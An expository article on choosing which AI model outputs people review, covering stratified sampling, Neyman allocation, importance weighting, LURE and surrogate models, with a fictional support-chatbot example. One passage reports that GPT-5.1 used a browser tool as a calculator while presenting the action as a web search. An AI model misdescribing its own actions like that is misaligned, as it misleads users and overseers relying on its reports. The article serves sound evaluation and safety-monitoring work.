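# Active selection of model outputs for human evaluation

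## Why it matters which outputs people review

Active selection of model outputs for human evaluation means using a rule to decide which of an AI model's outputs people will read and judge. A rule is needed because a widely used model produces far more outputs than people can read. By mid-2025 users were sending ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each answer can judge 240 in an eight-hour day. Even a product with a thousandth of ChatGPT's traffic has too many answers to review, and the problem recurs with every release. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) lists the occasions for evaluation: choosing among candidate models during training, checking each release against the one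 before, monitoring quality and safety after launch, and covering the many less common subjects that users bring up.

Automated graders are models or metrics that score outputs cheaply but with errors. They can score every output, but somebody still has to check them against human judgment. In *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?* (2025), Zouhar, Cui and Sachan call human evaluation the gold standard for generated text and note that evaluators on a budget usually pick a random subset of the test items.

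Whether a random subset is the right choice depends on why a team is reviewing outputs. If it wants to estimate what share of the answers fail, it needs a sample that resembles everything the model does. If it wants to find failures so that engineers can fix them, and cares much less how common they are, it will find more by reviewing the kinds of outputs that fail often. If it must decide which of two versions of a model to ship, the informative questions are the ones on which the versions differ, and those may be neither typical nor especially hard.

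### A fictional support assistant

In this fictional example, a company's chatbot has produced 10,000 answers to customers' support questions. These answers form the pool from which the company chooses items for review. A review is one person's judgment of one output, or of one pair of outputs when two versions are compared. Here, each review ends in a pass or a fail.

Of the 10,000 answers, 8,000 are to easy questions, and 2% of those fail. The other 2,000 are to hard questions, and 30% of those fail. That makes 160 failures on easy questions and 600 on hard ones, for a total of 760, or 7.6% of the pool. The company doesn't know any of these failure rates. It can tell which questions are easy and which are hard, but somebody has to read an answer to find out whether it is good, and the company can pay for 300 reviews.

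The default is uniform sampling: pick the 300 at random, with the same chance for every answer. About 240 will be easy and 60 hard, the reviewers will find around 23 failures, and the share of failures in the sample becomes the estimate for the pool. It will almost never come out at exactly 7.6%. Statisticians describe the error by imagining that the company repeats the whole exercise many times. Bias is the gap between the average of all those estimates and the truth, and under uniform sampling it is zero. Variance measures how widely the estimates scatter around their own average. Its square root, the standard error, is handier because it comes in the same units as the estimate. For a share $p$ and $n$ reviews it is

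$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.076 \times 0.924}{300}} \approx 0.015,$$

or about 1.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval reaches roughly two standard errors to either side of the estimate, and intervals made this way contain the true figure in about 95 repetitions out of 100. A sample that happened to land on 7.6% would give an interval from about 4.6% to 10.6%.

That is a wide interval if the company wants to know whether it has a 5% problem or a 10% problem. Because $n$ is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many reviews, or 1,200. Choosing which outputs to review can reduce the error without adding reviews. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models classifying text in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, and typically cut the estimation error by 25% to 50% compared with uniform sampling. They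 measured squared error, so if a cut of that size carried over to the support assistant, 300 reviews would be about as informative as 400 to 600 uniformly sampled ones.

Suppose the company spends all 300 reviews on hard answers because reading easy ones seems like a waste of time. The reviewers find about 90 failures instead of 23, which is very useful to the engineers. But the sample puts the failure rate at 30%, with an interval from about 25% to 35%, when the true rate is 7.6%. Mean squared error, the usual measure of total error, is the square of the bias plus the variance. Here the bias is 22.4 points and the standard error is only about 2.5, so almost all of the error comes from bias. Reviewing more hard answers would narrow the interval without reducing the bias.

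The company could review hard answers more often and still get 7.6% on average by giving each review an importance weight that corrects for its answer's higher chance of selection. But this works only if every answer had some chance of selection, and the hard-only sample excluded the easy ones. That sample also misses every failure among the easy answers, which is about a fifth of all failures. Uniform sampling can miss rare faults too. If ten answers in the pool share a serious one, 300 uniform reviews will miss all ten about 74% of the time.

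A subtler problem arises when comparing versions. Suppose the company collects the 760 questions that the current version got wrong and gives them to a new version that is no better. The new version fails as often as the old one on both easy and hard questions, but within each group its failures are unrelated to the old version's. On this test set, the old version fails 100% of the time because the company chose only questions it got wrong. The new version fails about 24% of the time and appears much better, because the set excludes the questions that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong.

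Difficulty is the wrong criterion for choosing outputs to review. Zouhar and colleagues point out that an item on which every model does very well, or every model does very badly, contributes little to ranking them. If a company is choosing between two versions of a model, a question that both fail uses up reviews without helping it decide which to ship.

The 7.6% figure also assumes that the pool represents the inputs the company cares about, which are presumably the questions its customers will ask. The target distribution is the mix of inputs that the quality figure should describe. If the pool holds last month's questions and a new product launches tomorrow, uniform sampling gives an unbiased estimate of quality on last month's questions rather than on the target distribution. Evaluators of real systems face this problem from the start. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating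 Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the final answer and had a newer model write a new one. They excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and traffic from other companies' software, so they describe their estimates as most representative of the conversations that remained.

### Hard prompts and ordinary traffic at OpenAI

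OpenAI publishes results from both kinds of sample in its system cards, the safety documents it issues with new models. The cards include scores on deliberately difficult prompts, built around cases that earlier models handled badly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.948 for sexual content on these prompts, meaning that about 5% of its responses broke the policy. For the same model and category, the card forecasts a violation rate of about 0.07% from a uniform sample of ordinary conversations. The rate on the difficult prompts is more than 70 times as high. OpenAI labelled the responses from ordinary conversations automatically, so the lower figure includes any mistakes the labelling software made, but grading error is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

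The two samples gave opposite results. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better than its predecessor on the hard prompts, 0.948 against 0.944, but its violation rate in simulated traffic was 40% higher. The difference on the hard prompts is small enough to be noise, and the traffic result passed only a lenient significance test, so this one case is weak evidence.

Williams and colleagues took kinds of forbidden content whose rate in real traffic had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next, and checked which sample had correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall. The hard prompts were right in 7 of 13 cases, about as good as chance, while the uniform sample of earlier traffic, replayed through the new model, was right in 12. Thirteen cases is a small number, automated graders did the judging, and the researchers were testing their own employer's method. Still, OpenAI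 was using these hard prompts for launch decisions.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports a test of factual accuracy that draws partly on conversations in which users had flagged errors, and warns that the results do not reflect how common errors are in production. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, repeats the warning for the hard prompts. It also describes a problem similar to the support company's. Older models did worse than Astra on one test of jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a model into ignoring its rules. OpenAI says this is expected because attack software had written the prompts specifically to defeat earlier models.

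Hard prompts are still needed because ordinary traffic contains too few of the worst cases. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the lower limit of the traffic method at about one occurrence in 200,000 messages, and notes that a failure that happens once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of a million (the chance is about one in ten). But ordinary traffic can be the better place to look for failures that are merely unfamiliar, because targeted tests look for failures that somebody has already thought of. For example, GPT-5.1 sometimes used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a web search, and OpenAI found in a retrospective analysis that an automated audit of replayed traffic would have exposed this before release.

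### Why rules from training don't carry over

Machine learning has a much older literature on choosing data by rule, but most of it is about training. In active learning, a rule selects the examples that people should label so that a model learns as much as possible from few labels. In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) argued that choosing test items to label, so that a fixed model's performance can be estimated with fewer labels, needs its own rules rather than reusing those of active learning.

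Active testing evaluates a fixed model, so a label is useful only for improving the estimate of that model's performance. This differs from active learning, where every label changes the model and is valued by how much it improves it.

Whether to review outputs that have no settled verdict depends on whether the reviews will be used for training or testing. Two competent reviewers may disagree about a reply to an ambiguous complaint, for example, and more data won't settle the disagreement. A good rule for choosing training data avoids such items because there is nothing to learn from them, but a tester can't exclude them because they contribute to the failure rate like any other item.

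Selection bias also matters differently in evaluation than in training. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, examined 15 much-cited papers on active learning with neural networks and found that only two mentioned the bias from selective sampling, and neither corrected it. The methods worked anyway because overfitting partly cancels this bias in neural networks. Actively chosen examples are harder than average, so they make a model's error look larger than it is. Overfitting makes the error look smaller, because a model fits the data it has trained on better than it fits new data. When Farquhar and colleagues removed the selection bias while training networks to read handwritten digits, the networks came out slightly worse. Linear regression, which has little room to overfit, came out better. At test time there is no overfitting to offset the bias.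 Kossen and colleagues confirmed that choosing uncertain items and then taking a plain average clearly overstates the model's error.

They also ran a direct contest between a favourite training rule and a simpler one. The simple rule is predictive entropy, $H = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$, where $p(y)$ is the probability that the model gives to each possible answer $y$. It is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly. The training rule, mutual information, needs a model that comes as a range of plausible versions instead of a single one. It takes the entropy of the versions' averaged prediction and subtracts the average of their separate entropies:

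$$I = H\big[\text{average prediction}\big] - \text{average of } H\big[\text{each version's prediction}\big].$$

Suppose a model classifies two photographs of clothing. For the first, every version of the model gives even odds between a shirt and a coat. For the second, half the versions are certain it shows a shirt and half are certain it shows a coat. The averaged prediction is fifty-fifty for both, so both have the maximum entropy of one bit, but the mutual information is zero for the first and one bit for the second. Selecting by mutual information therefore favors the second. This is sensible for training, since a label can resolve disagreement between versions but not ambiguity in a photograph. It is a mistake for testing, because if the first photograph really is ambiguous, the model will be wrong about that kind of photograph half the time, and reviewers will be less likely to see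 it.

The experiment used a Bayesian neural network, which provides such a range of versions, trained on 50,000 small pictures of clothes from the Fashion-MNIST dataset. The pool held another 10,000 pictures. Over several hundred runs, predictive entropy gave more accurate estimates of the model's error than mutual information did. With 400 labels the difference was statistically significant ($p \approx 0.0009$), and entropy was also more accurate than uniform sampling.

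Entropy is still not a safe choice. Kossen and colleagues found that it did worse than uniform sampling with an ordinary neural network trained on only 250 pictures, presumably because the network estimated its own uncertainty poorly. A year later, *Active Surrogate Estimators* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2022) also qualified the conclusion about training rules. It used a second model to predict the error on every item in the pool, including unlabelled ones. That model has to learn, so it is again useful to select items on which its versions disagree, provided the rule weights the disagreement by the size of the errors involved. Plain mutual information, which lacks this weighting, still did worse.

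## Reviewing likely errors more often without biasing the result

The support company wants to use more of its 300 reviews on hard answers, where most of the failures are, and still get an estimate that averages 7.6%. It can divide the pool into groups, fix the number of reviews for each group, and combine the results in the groups' true proportions. Or it can give every answer its own chance of selection and weight each verdict to compensate. With either method, bad guesses about where the failures are don't bias the estimate, but they do make it less precise, sometimes much less.

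### A fixed number of reviews for each group

A stratum is a group of similar items from which the evaluator draws a set number. The company has two, the 8,000 easy answers and the 2,000 hard ones. Suppose it draws 165 easy answers and 135 hard ones, at random within each stratum, and the reviewers fail 3 of the easy answers and 41 of the hard ones. The plain share of failures is 44 out of 300, or 14.7%, nearly twice the true rate. The stratified estimate weights each stratum's failure share by the stratum's share of the pool:

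$$0.8 \times \frac{3}{165} + 0.2 \times \frac{41}{135} \approx 0.075.$$

This estimate is unbiased because the company samples uniformly within each stratum and knows each stratum's exact size. However many answers it draws from a stratum, the share of failures among them equals the stratum's true share on average. The proof in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* covers any division of the pool and any allocation with at least one review per stratum.

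The variance of the estimate is

$$\sum_h \frac{W_h^2 S_h^2}{n_h},$$

where $W_h$ is the stratum's share of the pool, $n_h$ is its number of reviews and $S_h$ is the standard deviation of the verdicts within it. For pass/fail verdicts with failure rate $p_h$, $S_h=\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, give the exact version, which subtracts a term because the pool is finite. For the support company that term changes the results by only a review or two.

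Differences between the strata don't appear in the formula because the number of reviews in each stratum is fixed. A uniform sample of 300 may contain 50 hard answers or 70, and this variation moves the estimate. Even if the company divides its reviews in proportion to the strata's sizes, 80% easy and 20% hard, about 246 reviews are as precise as 300 uniform ones.

The company can do better by choosing a different split. One more review in a stratum reduces the variance by about $W_h^2S_h^2/n_h^2$. If this reduction were larger in one stratum than in the other, moving a review there would lower the total variance. At the best split, known as Neyman allocation, the reductions are therefore equal, so $n_h$ is proportional to $W_hS_h$.

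The product $W_hS_h$ is $0.8 \times 0.14 = 0.112$ for the easy answers and $0.2 \times 0.458 = 0.092$ for the hard ones, so about 55% of the reviews go to easy answers and 45% to hard ones. Easy answers still get more reviews because there are four times as many of them, but each hard answer is more than three times as likely to be reviewed as each easy one. The variance is now $(0.112+0.092)^2/n \approx 0.0415/n$, compared with $0.0702/n$ for uniform sampling, so about 177 reviews give the same precision as 300 uniformly sampled ones. If the company still reviews 300 answers, its standard error falls from 1.5 points to 1.2, and the reviewers find about 44 failures instead of 23.

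Strata whose verdicts vary more need more reviews. A stratum with a 98% failure rate needs no more reviews than an equally large one with a 2% rate, because the verdicts vary equally in both.

### Choosing the numbers before the failure rates are known

The company doesn't know $S_h$ when it starts. *TS-Neyman* (2026) points out that evaluators typically know the size of each stratum but have to learn the variances from the same observations they use for the estimate. One solution is a pilot. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) starts with ten reviews in every stratum and uses the results to divide up the rest of the budget.

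If the company reviews only ten easy answers, it has an 82% chance of seeing no failures. The estimate would then be $S_h=0$, and a stratum that contains 160 failures would get no further reviews. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* avoids this by adding half a pass and half a failure to each pilot, so that zero failures in ten becomes an estimated rate of $0.5/11$, or 4.5%. If the company then finds three failures among ten hard answers, it reviews about 190 easy answers and 110 hard ones, instead of the ideal 165 and 135. The variance from this split is only 3% above the minimum, because variance changes slowly near the best split.

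If the company uses a pilot to decide where to send further reviews, pooling all the reviews gives a failure rate estimate that is too low on average. When the pilot happens to find few failures in a stratum, the company sends few further reviews there, so the low estimate changes little. When it happens to find many, the company sends more reviews, which pull the estimate back down. The company can avoid this bias by treating the pilot answers as known and using only the later reviews to estimate the failure rate among the stratum's remaining outputs.

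Evaluators can use scores from an automated grader instead of running a pilot. Liu and colleagues tested this on stored human judgments, revealing only those each method selected. The data included preferences between pairs of answers, from three datasets, and judgments of whether cited evidence supported the answers of 19 question-answering systems. They sorted the outputs into ten strata by score and let each method select up to a quarter of the pool.

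Dividing the reviews among the score strata in proportion to stratum size already reduced the squared error considerably. Without the strata, the error was 7% to 62% higher on the preference data, and more than twice as high for over half of the 19 systems. The gain disappeared when the researchers shuffled the scores, so it came from the information in them.

Assigning different numbers of reviews to the strata was riskier. When Liu and colleagues used the grader's own uncertainty to estimate $S_h$, the error fell for 13 of the 19 systems, but the effect ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the best case, people's verdicts didn't vary at all in the five lowest-scoring strata, so reviewing fewer of their answers did no harm. In the worst case, scores in the top stratum were close to 1, which implied almost no variation, so the rule cut its reviews from 25 to 5. But people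 had approved only 77% of the answers in that stratum. With 100 answers in the stratum, the cut multiplied its contribution to the squared error by more than six.

Overconfidence seems to be the main problem. When Liu and colleagues made the scores more confident, the error rose in 26 of 27 configurations, and making them less confident reduced it in 20. They also tried using a pilot to adjust the numbers within limits. This reduced the error for 17 of the 19 systems but in only one of eight preference configurations. The ordinary 95% intervals for the 19 systems contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with strata based on scores and reviewing each stratum in proportion to its size, which seems right unless the evaluator has good evidence about where verdicts vary.

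Even slightly uneven sampling can reduce the number of labels needed. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* adds a constant of 0.75 to each stratum's estimated standard deviation. For pass/fail outcomes the standard deviation can't exceed 0.5, so an output in one stratum is never much more than 1.7 times as likely to be picked as an output in another. On four benchmarks the method matched uniform sampling with 15% to 28% fewer labels. The benchmarks used questions with known correct answers, which are less noisy than human judgments of open-ended text.

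On MMLU-Redux, a benchmark of exam questions, the squared error from reviewing in proportion to size was on average 91% of uniform sampling's. The cautious tilt reduced this to 84%, and true Neyman allocation, which needs the answers in advance, to 83%. These simulations are noisy enough that, with 100 labels, the tilt appeared to beat Neyman allocation, the theoretical optimum, by five points.

Using more strata makes each one more uniform but leaves fewer reviews for each. In the MMLU-Redux tests, five strata did better than two or eight. For one of the preference datasets, Liu and colleagues found that spreading 100 labels over 40 strata left 30 strata with only two labels each, and that halving the number of strata reduced the error.

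### A separate chance for every answer

Within a stratum, every answer has the same chance of selection, but the company may be able to tell which answers are more likely to fail. A surrogate model, a second model that predicts the reviewer's judgment, can estimate each answer's probability of failure.

Let $q_i$ be the chance that a given draw picks answer $i$. Under uniform sampling from a pool of $N$ answers it would be $1/N$, so the importance weight is $1/(Nq_i)$. An answer with three times its uniform chance counts for a third of a review. The estimate from $n$ draws is

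$$\hat R = \frac{1}{n}\sum \frac{\ell_i}{Nq_i},$$

where the sum runs over the draws and the loss $\ell_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The same formula works for any numerical measure of how bad an output is.

Each draw picks answer $i$ with probability $q_i$ and counts it as $\ell_i/(Nq_i)$. Multiplying the two cancels $q_i$, so the answer contributes $\ell_i/N$ on average, the same as it contributes to the true failure rate. The estimate is therefore unbiased as long as every probability is above zero. If the company never sampled the easy answers, the weighted estimate would average 6.0% instead of 7.6%.

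To find the best probabilities, start from the variance. If the company can draw the same answer more than once, it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i \frac{E[\ell_i^2]}{q_i} - R^2\right),$$

where $R$ is the pool's true average loss and $E[\ell_i^2]$ is the expected squared loss, which allows for not knowing the verdict in advance. Only the sum depends on the probabilities. Raising $q_i$ slightly reduces the sum at a rate of $E[\ell_i^2]/q_i^2$, and at the optimum this rate has to be the same for every answer, or the company could gain by shifting probability from one answer to another. So

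$$q_i \propto \sqrt{E[\ell_i^2]}.$$

With pass/fail verdicts, the squared loss equals the loss, so its expected value is the failure probability $p_i$, and the best $q_i$ is proportional to $\sqrt{p_i}$. Each hard answer at the support company should be $\sqrt{0.30/0.02}\approx 3.9$ times as likely to be drawn as each easy one. About 187 reviews drawn this way give as precise an estimate as 300 drawn uniformly. That is slightly more than the 177 needed with Neyman allocation, because chance again decides how many hard answers are in the sample.

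Sampling in proportion to $p_i$ itself is a more obvious rule, but it is no more precise than uniform sampling. Setting $q_i = p_i/(NR)$ in the variance formula gives $(R-R^2)/n$, the variance of uniform sampling. An answer 15 times as likely to fail would be 15 times as likely to be reviewed, so 79% of the company's reviews would be of hard answers. Out of 300 reviews, only about 63 would be of easy answers, with one or two failures among them. Each of those failures would have a weight of 3.8 and move the estimate by 1.3 points, which adds enough noise to cancel the precision gained on the hard answers.

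The square-root rule for evaluating models goes back to *Active Risk Estimation*, a 2010 paper by Sawade, Landwehr, Bickel and Scheffer, which Sawade (2013), in *Active Evaluation of Predictive Models*, developed further. Their estimate divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$. This keeps an estimated failure rate between 0% and 100%, which the plain version doesn't guarantee. The cost is a small bias that shrinks faster than the standard error as reviews accumulate. It also changes the best rule, which for pass/fail verdicts becomes

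$$q_i \propto \sqrt{(1-2R)\,p_i + R^2}.$$

If half of all outputs fail, the rule reduces to uniform sampling. The rule depends on $R$, the failure rate the evaluator is trying to estimate, so Sawade substitutes the rate implied by the model's own probabilities.

The table shows each method applied to the support assistant. The figures are calculated as if the company knew the two failure rates and the pool were infinite.

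| Method | Share of reviews on hard answers | Reviews needed to match 300 uniform ones |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 20% | 300 |
| Strata, reviews in proportion to size | 20% | 246 |
| Strata, Neyman allocation | 45% | 177 |
| Individual chances, proportional to failure probability | 79% | 300 |
| Individual chances, square root of failure probability | 49% | 187 |
| Sawade's rule, dividing by the sum of the weights | 46% | 212 |

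### Reviewing each answer only once

Sawade's method can draw the same answer twice, and if reviewers are consistent, the second review gives no new information. With the square-root rule, about seven of the company's 300 draws would be repeats. Repeats waste more of the draws when the pool is small. Kossen and colleagues found Sawade's method less accurate than their own on a pool of 45 items, though the gap narrowed as the pool grew.

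Removing each answer from the pool once somebody has reviewed it avoids repeat reviews. However, the probabilities then change after every draw and reviewed answers have no chance of being drawn again, so the ordinary weights no longer give an unbiased estimate. Farquhar and colleagues solved this with the levelled unbiased risk estimator (LURE).

Their solution begins by splitting the pool at each step into the answers already reviewed, whose losses are known, and the rest. The new draw only has to estimate the rest. At step $m$ this gives

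$$a_m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t<m}\ell_{i_t} + \frac{\ell_{i_m}}{Nq_m},$$

where $i_m$ is the answer drawn at step $m$ and $q_m$ is the chance it had of being drawn at that step.

In a pool of three answers, A, B and C, only A fails, so the true failure rate is 1/3. The evaluator draws A with probability 1/2 and B and C with probability 1/4 each. Drawing A gives an estimate of $1/(3\times\tfrac12)=2/3$, and drawing B or C gives zero, so the average estimate is 1/3. If B is drawn first, the evaluator then draws A with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3. Drawing A now gives $1/(3\times\tfrac23)=1/2$ and drawing C gives zero, so the average is again 1/3. If A is drawn first instead, its known failure contributes 1/3 to the next estimate and the remaining answers contribute nothing.

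Every $a_m$ is therefore unbiased, whatever happened earlier. The evaluator can change the probabilities after each review, as long as they don't depend on verdicts nobody has seen yet.

A plain average of the $a_m$ is also unbiased, but it counts early reviews too heavily because they reappear in every later step. If the company reviewed the whole pool in random order, the first answer would count almost twice and the last almost not at all. Farquhar and colleagues corrected this by taking a weighted average of the $a_m$. The coefficients depend only on the size of the pool, the number of reviews and the step, so the result is still unbiased. Collecting the terms for each answer gives LURE. With $M$ reviews in total, it multiplies the loss found at each step by a weight $v_m$, adds up the results and divides by $M$. The weight is

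$$v_m = 1+\frac{N-M}{N-m}\,(r_m-1),\qquad r_m=\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m}.$$

At step $m$ there are $N-m+1$ answers left, so $r_m$ is the chance of drawing the answer uniformly from those left, divided by the chance it actually had. If the two chances are equal, the weight is 1. The weights average 1 at every step and become more even as the reviews cover more of the pool. Under the square-root rule, the company's first draw has a weight of 1.56 if the answer is easy and 0.42 if it is hard.

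Yilmaz, Hayes and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Efficient Model Evaluation*, avoid repeats differently, by deciding separately for each item whether to include it, as if tossing a biased coin. This method, called Poisson sampling, lets the evaluator include especially important items with certainty. They showed that Poisson sampling has a lower expected error than sampling with replacement, and found the same in experiments on handwritten digits. The drawback is that the number of reviews varies. If the support company aimed for 300, it would typically end up within about 17 of that.

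### Results on images, and a disputed rule

Kossen and colleagues turned LURE into a full procedure for active testing. A surrogate model predicts the loss on every unlabelled item. The evaluator draws one item with probability proportional to the predicted loss, gets its label, computes its weight, and can retrain the surrogate on the new label before drawing again.

They tested this in 2021 on image classifiers, with pools of 1,000 test images. On Fashion-MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, active testing matched the precision of uniform sampling with about a quarter of the labels. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, it needed about half. These figures come from the median squared error over 1,000 test sets, and a median hardly changes if a few runs go badly wrong. Berrada and colleagues, who applied LURE to language models, also reported medians.

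The derivation above shows that sampling in proportion to expected loss isn't optimal in general when the verdict is uncertain, although Kossen and colleagues describe it as the best one can hope for with LURE and Berrada and colleagues call it optimal. Sampling in proportion to the loss is optimal when the losses are known. If the support company knew which 760 answers fail, it could give each of them a 1/760 chance of being drawn and the rest none. The first draw would be a failure with a weight of 760/10,000, so a single review would return exactly 7.6%. Kossen and colleagues replaced the known loss with its expected value, which leaves out the variance that comes from not knowing the verdict.

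In *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) use the square root of the expected squared loss and note that it approximates the ideal better. They credit this square-root rule to Kossen and colleagues, whose own paper gives the proportional rule.

The two rules coincide when $\sqrt{E[\ell_i^2]}$ is the same multiple of $E[\ell_i]$ for every item. This holds when the losses are known. It also holds for squared error in numerical predictions if the errors are normally distributed with mean zero, because the multiple is then $\sqrt3$ even if the errors vary more for some items than for others. For pass/fail verdicts, the rules coincide only if every output that can fail has the same chance of failing, so an evaluator who wants a failure rate should use the square-root rule.

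Yet Kossen and colleagues found similar savings when they estimated accuracy, a pass/fail measure, on CIFAR-10. Much of this is probably because they never let an item's chance of being selected fall below a fifth of what it would be under uniform sampling.

In a pool where nine outputs out of ten have a 0.2% chance of failing and the rest have a 70% chance, sampling strictly in proportion to the chance of failure takes 300 reviews to match 300 uniform ones, as always. Adding the minimum reduces this to about 60, and the square-root rule reduces it to about 46. Both make the safest-looking items more likely to be sampled.

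### Why every answer needs a minimum chance

The safeguard mainly protects against the surrogate's confident mistakes. Suppose the surrogate gives 100 of the support assistant's failures only a 0.1% chance each of being failures. If the company samples in proportion to predicted failure, each of these answers is about 1/76 as likely to be drawn as under uniform sampling, so it gets a weight of about 76. In about 96% of samples, none of them appears and the estimate is about one percentage point too low. In the rest, usually one appears and adds 25 percentage points to the estimated failure rate. The estimate is still correct on average over all possible samples, but the company draws only one sample.

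This problem is hard to detect from the sample because, until such an answer comes up, the weighted losses look well behaved and the calculated standard error is small. Berrada and colleagues estimated LURE's error from a single run by resampling its weighted losses, and their nominal 95% intervals contained the true error 88% of the time.

With the minimum of a fifth, no weight can be much above 5, and each hidden failure adds at most about 1.7 points. The square-root rule alone would give such a failure a weight of about 7. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues get a similar guarantee by mixing in a little uniform sampling. Yilmaz and colleagues adjust the predictions, replacing each probability $p$ with $0.9p+0.05$, so that every output has at least a 5% predicted chance of failing. The $R^2$ term in Sawade's rule has the same effect, but it is tiny if the model's probabilities imply almost no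 errors, so he suggests setting a lower limit on $R$.

Confident mistakes occur in practice. Kossen and colleagues found that a CIFAR-100 classifier's own uncertainty underestimated some of its losses by orders of magnitude. Berrada and colleagues traced one poor result from active testing to wrong labels in a dataset of film reviews. The mechanism is probably similar. When the surrogate and the model under test both confidently give the right answer to a mislabeled item, the item has a small chance of selection, but its wrong label produces a large loss.

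The problem may be worse for models that write free text. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* reports that two versions of LURE, using different measures of the surrogate's uncertainty, failed to beat uniform sampling on any of its four benchmarks. The paper attributes this to large weights on items that were easy for the surrogate but not for the tested model. It therefore uses strata, where a misjudged answer has the same chance of selection as everything else in its stratum. Under Neyman allocation, the support company's weights would be about 1.45 for every easy answer and 0.44 for every hard one, including the 100 that the surrogate misjudged.

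## Predicting which outputs are most informative to review

An evaluator who wants to review likely failures more often needs to predict each output's chance of failure. The support company could base this prediction on whether a question was easy or hard, but most evaluators have to compute a signal. They can use the tested model's uncertainty about its own answer, its disagreement with a surrogate model, how much the meaning varies across a model's repeated answers to the same prompt, or how earlier models did on the same items.

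### The model's own uncertainty

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and computes a probability for every possible next token. In a classification task, the evaluator can use the probability of each label to calculate the predictive entropy. For longer answers, the evaluator can average the entropy over all the tokens. These methods require no training, but they do require the probabilities, which companies that sell online access to their models generally don't provide.

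Entropy's main weakness is that it misses confident errors. Suppose a classifier assigns 99% probability to one label and 1% to the other. The entropy, using natural logarithms, is 0.06. This is also the expected logarithmic loss (minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label) if the classifier's probabilities are right. But if the first label is wrong, the loss is 4.6. Ranking by entropy puts this item near the bottom of the pool, even though its loss is among the highest.

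In their work on active surrogate estimators, Kossen and colleagues warn against using a model to predict its own errors. The predictor's mistakes should be as unrelated as possible to those of the model being tested.

Suppose the support assistant assigns low confidence to 2,000 of its 10,000 answers, and half of the 760 failures are among them. The failure rate is then 19% for the low-confidence answers and 4.75% for the others. If the company knew these rates and used the square-root rule, it would need 268 reviews to match the precision of 300 chosen uniformly. Now suppose the company takes the rates from the assistant's own probabilities, which correctly imply 19% for the low-confidence answers but only 0.5% for the others. It would then need 359 reviews for the same precision, more than with uniform sampling.

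Selecting by entropy has helped in some experiments and hurt in others. Kossen and colleagues (2021) found that it helped with one of the image classifiers they tested and hurt with another, a ResNet. In *Generative Active Testing* (2026), Anantha Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to sort news articles into four categories. Selecting articles by the model's entropy gave a squared error 61% higher than selecting them at random. With BART, an older model trained specifically for classification, the error was 19% higher.

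### Disagreement with a surrogate model

A surrogate model supplies a second opinion about the correct answer. Let $\pi(y)$ be the surrogate's probability for answer $y$ and $f(y)$ the tested model's. Under logarithmic loss, the expected loss according to the surrogate is the cross-entropy

$$-\sum_y \pi(y)\log f(y).$$

If the surrogate gives only 30% to the first label, which the classifier gave 99%, the cross-entropy is 3.2, nearly 60 times the classifier's own entropy, and the item becomes a priority for review. If the surrogate also gives the label 99%, the score stays at 0.06, so an error that both models make with confidence is as hard to find as it was using the classifier's entropy alone.

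To use a surrogate, the evaluator has to train or prompt a second model and run it on the whole pool. If the surrogate is weaker than the model being evaluated, many of the disagreements between them will be the surrogate's mistakes, and reviewing those outputs wastes effort. Failures that the surrogate wrongly predicts to be safe also carry large importance weights.

A poor surrogate can make selection less accurate than uniform sampling. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues tested surrogate-guided selection with LURE, the estimator for sampling without repeats, on the image datasets CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Across 1,000 trials with up to 500 labels each, uniform sampling was more accurate on both datasets, probably because the surrogate's predicted losses were far from the real ones. In 2021, the same approach had halved the number of labels needed on CIFAR-100, with a different classifier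 and surrogate.

### Letting the surrogate supply the missing labels

With LURE, the surrogate only influences which outputs people review, and the estimate comes from the reviewers' verdicts. An active surrogate estimator also takes the estimate itself from the surrogate. People's labels serve to train the surrogate, which then predicts the loss on every item in the pool:

$$\hat R_{\text{ASE}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_y \pi(y\mid x_i)\,\ell\big(f(x_i),y\big).$$

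Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th item, and $\ell$ is the loss if the correct answer is $y$. The sum covers the whole pool, so the estimate uses the surrogate's prediction even for labelled items.

Kossen and colleagues had several reasons for this design. In weighted sampling, the first draws come from a surrogate that has learned little, and their badly chosen weights remain in the estimate after the surrogate improves. An active surrogate estimator recalculates every prediction each time it retrains, and it can also smooth over noisy labels. Because it has no importance weights, the evaluator doesn't have to select items at random and can label whichever one looks most useful.

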